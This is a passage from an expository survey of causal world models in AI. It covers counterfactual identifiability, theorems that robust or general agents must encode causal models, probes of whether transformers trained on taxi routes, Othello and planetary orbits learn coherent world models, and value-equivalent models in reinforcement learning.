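
T_a′ ∘ G_a′ ∘ G_a⁻¹ ∘ T_a⁻¹.

In the drone example, G_a changes nothing and G_a′ flips the sign. The original model and the relabelled one get identical scores on any test that depends only on the predicted distribution for each action, including tests of likelihood and calibration. Neither greater accuracy nor greater capacity can distinguish them, since both models may already be perfect by those measures and a larger network can represent both. For invertible models of this kind, relabelling is the only source of ambiguity. The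 ambiguity disappears only when the dynamics are deterministic, because then there is no noise to relabel.

Relabelling is harmless if G is the same for every action, because G_a′ and G_a⁻¹ then cancel and the counterfactual is unchanged. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) makes a related point about a model's internal variables. Renumbering the objects in a scene, or measuring a hidden quantity on a different scale, can leave the mechanisms unchanged, so requiring the data to single out one model would be too strict. The data need only determine the model up to changes that do not matter for its intended use. If that use is answering counterfactual questions, a relabelling that differs between actions does matter.

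The theorem does not imply that a trained network will learn a bad labelling. Networks usually share most of their weights between actions, which might well favour a sensible labelling. But the labelling would then depend on the network's design as well as the data, and held-out data from the same source could not show whether it was correct.

Researchers nevertheless increasingly see world models as general-purpose simulators that can support counterfactual reasoning, according to *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026). Zhang and colleagues quote the developers of two driving models, Vista and Drive-WM, who describe their models' output for alternative actions as counterfactual. Zhang and colleagues point out that this output may not even correctly predict the effect of an intervention, because the recorded action may reveal something about the world that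 the earlier video does not, much as a hug in the forest was a sign of the teddy bear.

### Which assumptions settle which questions

All these results concern someone who excludes no model in advance. Bareinboim and colleagues add in a footnote that their theorem is not a general proof that causal inference is impossible, since much of the field studies which assumptions make it possible. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, researchers often restrict themselves to a smaller class of models, and this can remove the rivals that cause the trouble. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as an engine that takes in a question, some data and a model that encodes assumptions, and reports whether the question has an answer. The strongest reply to the pessimistic reading of the theorem is therefore that real systems come with extra structure. How much this helps depends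 on the structure:

| Added to observational data | Interventions | Counterfactuals about one event |
|---|---|---|
| Time order alone | Not settled | Not settled |
| Time order and a record of every common cause | Settled for actions in the data | Not settled |
| Randomised experiments | Settled for the actions tried | Not settled |
| Several environments | Often settled | Settled only under strong assumptions |
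| Short, smooth motion with separate forces | Not settled | Roughly settled, if interventions are |
| A disturbance that preserves rank | Not settled | Settled, if interventions are |
| A known mechanism | Settled | Settled |

Time order excludes arrows that run from later events to earlier ones, so it would distinguish the three equivalent graphs if X came before Z and Z before Y. It does not exclude a hidden cause that came before X, Z and Y. Bareinboim and colleagues build a rival model for correlated variables in which one hidden cause produces everything, and that model is compatible with any time order. The analyst therefore also needs a record of the common causes. For a world model, *Counterfactual World Models* states this requirement as a condition on how the recorded actions were chosen. The condition is met when an autopilot steers by the same camera images that the model receives,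 with some random exploration, but not when a skipper feels the current and steers against it.

Experiments remove this problem because a randomly chosen action cannot depend on the current. But they don't make the landing points U and 1 − U any easier to tell apart.

Data from several environments can partly substitute for experiments. Suppose that Z copies X with one error in ten in two cities, and that X is 1 in 50% of cases in the first city and 90% in the second. An analyst who wrongly believes that Z causes X would expect the share of cases with X = 1 among those with Z = 1 to be the same in both cities, but it rises from 90% in the first to about 99% in the second. This is evidence against the analyst's model, provided that the cities differ only in how common X is.

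Data from different environments can even help identify the coupling, if the environments change the hidden disturbance but not the mechanism. Suppose that in the rainy season the boat's landing point under a averages 2/3 instead of 1/2. Its landing point under a′ would then average 2/3 if the mechanism is U and 1/3 if it is 1 − U, so trials in both seasons would distinguish the two. This works only if the mechanism is the same in both seasons, which is itself an assumption about the hidden part of the system.

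Counterfactuals generally need stronger assumptions of this sort. One possible assumption is that a stronger current carries the boat further under every action. An event then keeps its rank, so a landing point at the 90th percentile under a corresponds to the 90th percentile under a′, and the answer to the boat question is 0.9. Another possible assumption is that the disturbance adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the action.

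Physics sometimes supports the second assumption. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, like a boat's motor and a current, then over a short time each barely alters the effect of the other. *Counterfactual World Models* builds a correction on this fact. Smoothness alone would not support the assumption, since both U and 1 − U vary smoothly. The argument from separate forces fails for a worn motor that delivers only part of the commanded power, because the lost power then depends on the command.

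An experiment can check a claim about interventions, at least in principle, by trying the action. But records of single outcomes cannot verify a claim about the coupling, such as that a disturbance is additive or preserves rank, however plausible the physics. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls assumptions like these structural commitments and says they do not follow automatically from scale. It recommends that a system that cannot verify them report a range of answers, or how the answer depends on the assumed causes, instead of one confident trajectory.

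## The view that capable agents must have a nearly correct causal model

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, prove that under certain assumptions, an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model, whatever its design or training. If this holds for real agents, a seriously wrong causal model will lead to bad decisions under some changes of conditions.

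The idea that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls is older. Many people draw it from the "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. But as Richens and Everitt point out, the theorem shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and that response could be trivial. Their own theorems apply to agents that make good decisions under many different conditions, which an agent with a trivial response cannot do.

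### Three theorems about robust agents

The agent in these theorems makes a single decision, perhaps after observing part of its environment. It then receives a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. The utility depends on the decision and the environment. The description of the environment includes every common cause of its variables, though the agent may observe few of them or none.

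The environment shifts through local interventions, each of which changes a variable without regard to the others. An intervention might hold the variable at a fixed value, add a constant to it, or swap its yes and no values. A mixture applies each of several local interventions with a given probability, such as closing a bridge on 30% of days and leaving it alone on the rest. One can define all these shifts without knowing the causal graph. Defining a shift that made traffic jams depend more strongly on rain would require that knowledge, because the shift would be impossible if jams caused rain.

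Theorem 1 is about an agent that makes the best possible decision after every mixture of local interventions. For almost every decision problem, the agent's choices determine the causal graph over the direct and indirect causes of its utility, along with the probabilities of those causes. The agent can be wrong about anything that does not affect its utility. The theorem also requires that the best decision depends on the environment, since otherwise an agent could always make the same decision without knowing anything. "Almost every" has the same meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is a cause that makes outcomes more variable without changing the average utility, because an agent that maximises the average can ignore it.

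Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. Write P(v | pa) for the probability that a variable takes the value v when its direct causes take the values pa. If the agent's regret is at most δ after every shift, its choices determine estimates P′ with

|P′(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly while δ is small.

Theorem 3 proves the converse. An exact causal model is enough to work out the best decision after any shift, and a model whose probabilities are off by at most a small ε is enough to find decisions whose regret grows linearly in ε. This holds for any utility that depends on the same variables, so an agent that handles one goal under all these shifts has enough information to pursue any other goal in that environment.

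Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions from the first day, without experimenting on patients, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. A medical AI system would need the same knowledge to do this job.

### Reading a probability from a switching point

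A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a navigation program sends a driver either over a bridge or through a tunnel. The bridge is 10 minutes faster than the tunnel when it is clear and 15 minutes slower when it is jammed. It rains on half of all days, and the bridge jams on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The program cannot see the weather or the bridge, but it receives a description of any change in conditions. An observer knows the times but none of the probabilities, and wants to infer p, the chance of a jam when it rains, from the program's choices.

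If it rained every day, the bridge would save 10(1 − p) − 15p = 10 − 25p minutes on average. Since p is really 0.8, this is a loss of 10 minutes, and an optimal program chooses the tunnel. If the police kept the bridge clear every day, it would choose the bridge. Now suppose that it rains on a share q of days and the police keep the bridge clear on the others. The average saving from the bridge is then

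q(10 − 25p) + (1 − q) · 10 = 10 − 25pq,

which is zero when q = 0.4/p. The observer raises q from 0 and sees the program switch from the bridge to the tunnel at q = 0.5, so p must be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

On dry days the program prefers the bridge, so the observer mixes them with days when the bridge is certain to be jammed. If the chance of a jam in dry weather is p₀, the switch comes at q = 0.6/(1 − p₀). The program switches at 0.75, which gives p₀ = 0.2. Changing the weather changes the rate of jams, so rain is a cause of jams. In a third mixture, of ordinary days and days with a cleared bridge, the program switches at q = 0.8. The bridge must therefore jam on half of ordinary days, which means it rains on half of them.

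With more variables, the proof works backwards from the utility to its direct causes, then to the causes of those causes, and so on. The observer finds what influences a given variable by holding all the others fixed and then changing them one at a time. A single program's choices can thus reveal relations among variables that the program never observes.

If regret can be as high as one minute, the program may switch at any point where the two routes differ by a minute or less, here anywhere from q = 0.45 to q = 0.55. The observer's estimate of p could then be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. Limiting regret to half a minute narrows this range to 0.76 to 0.84, and limiting it to a tenth of a minute narrows it to 0.79 to 0.81.

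Imprecise estimates can hide weak causes. If rain raised the chance of a jam only from 0.50 to 0.55, an observer who allowed for a minute's regret might conclude that the chance was between 0.50 and 0.61 on rainy days and between 0.45 and 0.55 on dry ones. Because these ranges overlap, the observer could not be sure that rain mattered and would leave out the arrow. The procedure never adds a false arrow, and it misses only those that represent effects that are small relative to the regret.

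Richens and Everitt tried the two-variable procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a decision between two options and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse option was within the regret limit. When the limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options before the shift, the procedure still correctly identified which variable caused the other in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that an agent's choices can reveal causal structure even if the agent is not close to perfect. But the researchers calculated the choices instead of training agents, and their observer knew the utility and could set both hidden variables at will.

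### What follows for an agent with a wrong model

Theorem 2 also implies that if an agent acts on a causal model whose probabilities are off by more than γ(δ), its regret must exceed δ under at least one shift in the class.

Suppose another navigation program has no arrow from rain to jams, and predicts a jam with probability 0.5 whatever the weather. It expects the bridge to be 2.5 minutes slower than the tunnel on average, so it always chooses the tunnel. This is the right choice in ordinary conditions, and even more clearly so in a very wet season. In a dry season, the bridge would save 5 minutes per trip, but the program would still choose the tunnel. If the city never has a dry season, nobody may notice the error. The theorem guarantees that some shift in conditions would reveal the error, but not that this shift is likely or that a developer would think to test it.

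The theorem also does not imply that training will produce a robust agent. Suppose a program learns to diagnose a disease from a cough, using records that fit either the disease causing the cough or the cough causing the disease. The program is then used in a building where dust makes everyone cough. A cough there is no longer evidence of the disease if the disease causes coughing, but it predicts the disease as well as before if coughing causes the disease. Without a further assumption or data from other conditions, the program has no basis for deciding which diagnosis to make.

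Richens and Everitt conclude that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, and so cannot become robust in their sense. Their result is therefore compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. Together they imply that an agent trained only on observations will usually lack the information it needs to handle every shift, unless the designers' assumptions or the structure of the network supply it.

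### How demanding the assumptions are

The demand for good decisions after every local intervention is the hardest to meet. It covers every variable that matters to the utility, every value of those variables, and every mixture of interventions. No real agent has passed such a test, and nobody could run it in full, because there are infinitely many mixtures. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of shifts would still have a causal model, though a less complete one, but their theorems don't establish how complete it would be. The set of local interventions also leaves out some changes that matter in practice, such as a new goal, a new variable, or a hospital's decision to test a different selection of patients.

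Assuming that the agent receives a description of each shift makes the result stronger, though the assumption may look just as unrealistic. An announced change is easier to adapt to than an unannounced one, because an agent can always ignore the announcement. Adapting to unannounced changes therefore requires at least the knowledge needed to adapt to announced ones.

The claim that an agent must already have a causal model applies only to agents that adapt to a shift without new experience. A navigation program that tried both routes for a few weeks after each change could find the better one without any information about rain. An observer could still work out the probabilities from the routes it settled on, but the program would have learned which route was better only after each change, so it would have no basis for a good decision on the first day after the next one.

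The theorems also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment. The navigation program meets this condition, because one driver's route does not change the weather or jam the bridge. Sending a pneumonia patient home violates it, because that changes the patient's care, which affects survival. Most problems in robotics and control violate it too. Richens and Everitt expected their first two theorems to extend to such cases, since the condition mainly simplifies the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as an industrial robot that moves around and transforms products. They also give an algorithm that recovers causal knowledge from the choices of optimal agents, and extend their results to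 sequences of decisions in partly observed environments. The restriction on decisions is therefore a weaker objection than the number of shifts.

### Agents that pursue long goals

An agent may also show its ability by achieving many different goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what this requires. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current state. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. A goal is a series of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a sequence of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

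Suppose that on every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that for n > 1 its choices determine an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 1/2 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.03 when n = 501. With δ = 0.9, the error at n = 501 is still at most 0.1, so long goals require accurate knowledge even from an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

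Rare events are an exception. If a transition has probability 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 51 could be wrong by almost 0.007, more than six times the probability. It might do well on all its goals without distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand accident from an impossible one.

Richens and colleagues also tested whether the result depends on the strict guarantee. They trained agents on random experience of an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, each agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful limit on the error. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

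Agents that look only one step ahead do not need a world model. A second theorem concerns goals that the agent must reach immediately after its first action. Even if an agent always makes the best choice for such goals, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. For example, an agent choosing between two buttons to open a door only needs to know which is more likely to work. It would press the left button whether the left and right buttons worked 90% and 50% of the time or 20% and 10%.

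The theorem about long goals guarantees less causal knowledge than the theorems about shifts. Suppose a robot controls a valve, and the state consists of the pressure in a pipe and the reading on its gauge. To plan well, the robot needs to know how likely each combination of pressure and reading is after each action. Richens and colleagues note that when two variables change in the same step, almost any such set of probabilities is compatible with a causal arrow in either direction between them. The robot could therefore achieve its goals as reliably as possible without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. The direction would matter if someone bent the needle by hand. An agent robust to all local interventions would have to know it, because bending the needle is one such intervention.

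Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The same caution applies to the earlier theorems, because a navigation program could satisfy them by storing a rule for every possible combination of conditions.

### Weaker guarantees and hidden states

Both sets of theorems require an agent to do well on every shift or every goal in a class. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces this requirement with a limit on average regret over a specified set of tasks. It also allows the agent to choose randomly between actions, as many trained systems do, and some of its results apply to agents that see only part of the environment's state.

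The proof treats tasks as bets. Suppose a robot will push a stiff door 100 times and must first bet on either "at most k openings" or "more than k". If each push opens the door with probability 0.3, the better bet is "more than k" for every k below 30 and "at most k" for every k from 30 up. An observer who sees where the robot switches can estimate the probability to within about 0.01.

A robot that sometimes bets at random has no sharp switching point, but its regret limits how often it can be wrong. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m. If the robot picks the worse side with probability w, its chance of winning falls short of the best possible by a share of

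w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

With odds of 0.9 to 0.1, a shortfall of 5% means that the robot picks the wrong side less than 6% of the time. With odds of 0.6 to 0.4, the same shortfall allows wrong choices up to 15% of the time, because each mistake adds less to the shortfall. For fully observed environments, Nayebi shows that low average regret on these bets gives a low average error in the recovered transition probabilities, and that accuracy improves with longer series of attempts. The average error can still be low when the error on a particular transition is large, which the stricter guarantee would have ruled out.

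When an agent sees only part of the state, two histories may end with the same observation but call for opposite bets about what will happen next. An agent whose memory does not distinguish them must bet wrongly after at least one, so an agent with low average regret must remember the difference. Even perfect bets may reveal only whether an event is more likely than not. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same best bets. An observer can recover the probabilities by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning.

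These probabilities concern future observations, and different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. An agent could therefore correctly predict everything it will see after each of its actions and still be wrong about the hidden causes. The theorems of Richens and Everitt allow less error in the causal model because they assume that the agent decides well even after interventions on variables it cannot see.

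None of these results guarantees correct counterfactuals about a particular event. The causal model that Richens and Everitt recover consists of a graph and probabilities, without the equations and hidden disturbances required for abduction. Nayebi proves that in a non-deterministic environment, knowing the exact probability of each next state after each action does not, in general, identify what would have happened under a different action. In the example of the boat with the hidden current, an agent could therefore choose between the two actions as well as anyone without knowing which of the two mechanisms was right.

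## The view that learned predictors hold many local rules and no single causal model

The theorems of Richens and Everitt apply to agents that decide well under many shifts, and few networks trained only to predict sequences have been shown to do this. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that such a network can predict almost perfectly while behaving as if it had a collection of task-specific rules of thumb rather than one coherent model. If they are right, the network's counterfactual errors will differ from task to task, and there may be no single wrong arrow or equation to correct.

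In the braking example, a network could learn two rules that both fit the data from city driving, one for how far a braking car travels and one for how long it takes to stop. The distance rule is the straight line from before, which gives 64 m at 100 km/h. The time rule happens to be correct and gives 7.2 seconds, in which a car braking steadily from 100 km/h covers 100 m. If someone asks whether a car at that speed would have hit a pedestrian 80 m ahead, the distance rule implies that it would have stopped in time, but the time rule implies that it would not.

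### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The argument began with *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. They generated the routes from a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence named an origin and a destination, then listed the turns between them as compass directions. The networks never saw the map and learned only to predict the next direction. One trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, and another on 91 million random walks.

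The networks seemed to have learned the city, since 97% of the shortest-route network's routes between new pairs of origin and destination were the shortest possible. But legal next moves are weak evidence of a correct model. The researchers show this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

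They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal way to continue one is also legal for the other. On a test of whether a network treated such pairs alike, the random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1 and the shortest-route network scored 0.10.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that the networks' routes implied. They sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections, and an algorithm followed each one turn by turn. The algorithm kept the real intersections in place and drew real streets wherever the turns allowed. If a route called for a street that did not exist, the algorithm added one, ending it wherever the route could then continue legally for longest. It also limited the length of streets and the number at each intersection. For the random-walk network, the resulting map included streets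 labelled north-west that headed east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the algorithm produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors did not explain how far the network's map differed from the real one.

The last test forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving some way to reach the destination. The table shows how many routes remained valid:

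| Chance of a forced detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest routes in the training data had about 40 turns on average, so a 1% chance of a forced turn at each one would affect roughly one route in three. About one in three failed, which suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to ruin a route.

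### Testing how a network extrapolates

The taxi tests evaluate a network on the task it was trained for. The 2025 paper examines how a trained network learns a new task from a few examples. Many functions fit a few examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them rather than others. For example, a physicist who sees a few measurements of a planet will prefer explanations that obey Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned how a domain works should likewise prefer functions that depend on the domain's true state. They call their test of this an inductive bias probe.

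Write φ(x) for the true state to which an input x leads, such as the board after a list of Othello moves. The probe has these steps:

1. Invent a task by giving each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, and label 100 inputs accordingly. Call this dataset D.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on D, which means training it a little further. Call the resulting predictor m_D.
3. Record the predictions of m_D for inputs outside D.
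4. Repeat with new labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

There is no correct answer for a state that does not appear in D, so accuracy would be meaningless. The probe instead compares the predictions for pairs of inputs, X and X′:

R-IB = E[ 1{m_D(X) = m_D(X′)} | φ(X) = φ(X′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1{m_D(X) = m_D(X′)} | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over datasets and pairs. R-IB measures how consistently the network gives the same prediction to inputs in the same state. D-IB measures how much it distinguishes between inputs in different states.

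For example, suppose a counter starts at the first of five positions in a row. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both take it to position 2. If the predictions for these two agree in 90 of the 100 rounds, the pair contributes 0.9 to R-IB. The sequence "right, right" leads to position 3, so its predictions should agree with those for "right" only when the random labels happen to match, which is about half the time. A network that gave every input the same answer would score 1 on R-IB but 0 on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.

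On this five-position lattice problem, a transformer's preferred moves were always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, five types of network chose legal moves more than 99% of the time but scored between 0.56 and 0.70 for R-IB and between 0.61 and 0.80 for D-IB. The networks tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the board it produced still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. Knowing which moves are legal is enough to predict the next move, but not to work out how the game would have gone after a different one.

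The Othello scores call for some caution. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, compared with 0.70 and 0.62 for the trained one. But when each learned to judge which color had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Training on the game had therefore taught the network something useful about the board that the earlier scores did not capture.

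### Planets without a law of gravity

For the best-known result in the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals. The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

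Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true force at 1% of the points in the orbits of our solar system's eight planets. The network predicted both the size and direction of the force poorly at other points. A much simpler method predicted the forces well using the two most similar labelled points, given the true masses, positions and velocities.

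Next they fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in about 9,000 solar systems. They took five samples of its predictions for other systems, which they call galaxies, and had a program search for a short formula that fitted each sample. The five formulas all differed, and none resembled Newton's. Three of them were

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) and F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)).

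From the predictions of the simpler method, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

If a planet had been twice as far from its star, the force would have been a quarter as strong. The first and third formulas don't contain r, so they would give an unchanged force. The second could give a stronger or weaker one. Counterfactual errors could therefore vary from case to case within a single network.

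The force between a planet and a much heavier star depends on the planet's mass, but the planet's path barely does, so the orbits may not identify the force. Vafa and colleagues therefore included the true force at two points of every test orbit, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again the search did not find Newton's law.

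The five formulas are weaker evidence for five local laws than they appear to be, because each "galaxy" was a new random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned network. The formulas most likely differ between draws because no short formula fits the predictions well. Formulas that each fit closely in one region and failed in the next would be better evidence for local rules. The experiment does show that the network did not learn Newton's law, even though it forecast orbits accurately and had true forces to learn from.

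### A network that fits ellipses and one that computes forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the failure came from the network's design. They made three changes, each adding an inductive bias much more general than Newton's law.

The first is spatial smoothness. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from its internal codes for the bins with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network that cannot measure distance accurately has little chance of computing a force that depends on it, so Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

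This made small errors accumulate until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. The second change, for stability, added random noise to the past positions during training, so that a network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs.

The third is temporal locality, which means limiting how far back the network can look. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

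r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the position and a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration. If it sees a hundred, it can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler could have done before Newton explained why planets move in ellipses.

Liu and colleagues tested how accurately a linear formula could recover each kind of quantity from the networks' internal activity:

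| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network that used more past positions also made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore favor the one that represents the force less accurately. The difference could matter if a collision had knocked the planet into a new orbit. A rule that fits one ellipse to all the past positions would then mix two orbits, but a rule based on force would need only two positions from after the collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would handle such unfamiliar cases better.

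The reply refutes any claim that transformers cannot represent forces. It also weakens the inference that a network with a poor score has no coherent model, since the network that sees 100 positions seems to have one, based on ellipses. As Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, the probe can only test for a model that the researcher specifies. But the reply does not show that the new networks would pass the original tests. In its simulations the sun's pull had the same strength in every orbit, so the networks never had to learn how force depends on mass. Finding the force in a network's activity also does not show that the network would use it on a new task.

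In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on planetary orbits to predict physical quantities as well as positions. Training on angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved the forecasts. But more accurate predictions of such quantities did not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable.

### When one map does emerge

In a reply to the taxi study, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. The network also uses this map to choose moves. When they edited its activity to represent a different intersection, one move from the destination, it chose the right move from the new location in more than half the trials for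 94% of the intersections they could test.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network fails on detours because it loses track of where the taxi is. Forced turns often leave the taxi far from its destination after many moves, a situation that training almost never included. When they strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position, success on detours rose from 63% to 72%. They also checked 146 pairs of routes from the test of whether the network treats routes to the same place alike. The network had located the taxi correctly after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test, so the tangled map was a poor guide to what this network had stored.

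For the shortest-route network, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position at only 13% of intersections, and none of its routes passed their detour test. The local-rules view therefore still looks plausible for this network. Much of the difference seems to come from the training data. Random walks include many turns that no sensible driver would choose, so they show what happens after a wide range of actions. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed after a few forced moves, while one trained on synthetic games performed almost as well as before.

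Training on a variety of tasks can also help, though not always. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving their coordinates. Networks trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities internally in very different ways, while those trained on two or three kinds arranged them much more similarly, even when they shared no kind of question.

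Park then fine-tuned a network already trained on all seven kinds of question to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could also use the new cities in other kinds of question, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. So a network can have a shared map and still learn a new fact in a form it can use for only one task. This matters for counterfactuals because changing one fact should change every answer that depends on it.

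### Wrong states and wrong arrows

These studies mainly test whether a network represents the state of the world correctly, not whether it has the right causal graph. In Othello and the taxi problem, the current state and the next move fully determine the next state. Abduction then means working out the state from the moves so far, and prediction means applying the rules or the map. The random-walk network mostly fails at abduction, because it has a good map but loses the taxi's position. A network that always tracked the taxi's position correctly, but had a one-way street reversed in its map, would fail at prediction.

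R-IB and D-IB measure only whether a network groups inputs by their true state. The robot that controls a valve could score perfectly on both and still treat the gauge's needle as the cause of the pressure in the pipe.

The force experiments come closer to testing a mechanism, because a causal model of the planets would include Newton's law. But a network that predicts the force in an existing orbit may still fail to predict how the orbit would change if the star became heavier. The forced detours are real interventions, but they change the taxi's moves while leaving the streets as they are. Finding a wrong causal arrow requires changing a suspected cause and checking whether the network predicts the right effects.

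## The view that a wrong causal model can be good enough

People who defend imperfect causal models argue that every model leaves something out, and that an error matters only if it changes an answer somebody uses. For example, a taxi network with one street reversed in its map will go wrong only on routes that use that street, so the mistake does no harm if no passenger ever needs it. Small errors also tend to do little harm, since under Richens and Everitt's bound, an agent whose probabilities are slightly off can still find decisions with little regret. And a model of limited size that stores details nobody asks about has less room for the details that matter.

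### Models that give the right values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this argument into a definition. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act from rewards. Many planners give each state s a value v(s), an estimate of the total reward still to come, and improve the estimate by looking one step ahead. For a policy π, the planner computes

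T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ].

Here A is the action that π chooses in s, r is the reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The planner uses its model only to compute this average. Grimm and colleagues therefore call two models value equivalent, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if they give the same T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

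Suppose a commuter can take a bridge, which takes 20 minutes on half of all mornings and 40 on the other half, or a tunnel, which always takes 32. A false model has the bridge taking exactly 30 minutes every day. If she only wants to keep her average journey short, the false model and the true one are value equivalent, because both give an average of 30 minutes for the bridge and 32 for the tunnel. With either model, she correctly chooses the bridge. If she never considers the ferry, no error in the model about the ferry affects her choice either.

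The equivalence no longer holds when her goal changes. If she has to catch a train 35 minutes after leaving home, she will always catch it by the tunnel but only half the time by the bridge. The false model predicts that she will catch it by either route.

Each added policy or function rules out more false models, and Grimm and colleagues show how quickly. In an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, take m policies and k functions, none of which is a combination of the others in its set. The transition models that remain value equivalent to the true one then form a set of dimension at most

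|S| (|S||A| − mk).

A transition model with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free parameters. Requiring it to give correct results for one policy per action and five functions leaves at most 200 of them free, and requiring this for ten functions leaves none. A model that must work for every policy and every goal must therefore be the true one.

The researchers collected data from random actions in three small tasks: moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained some models to predict the next state as well as possible and others to be value equivalent. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and their advantage was greatest when the models had little capacity.

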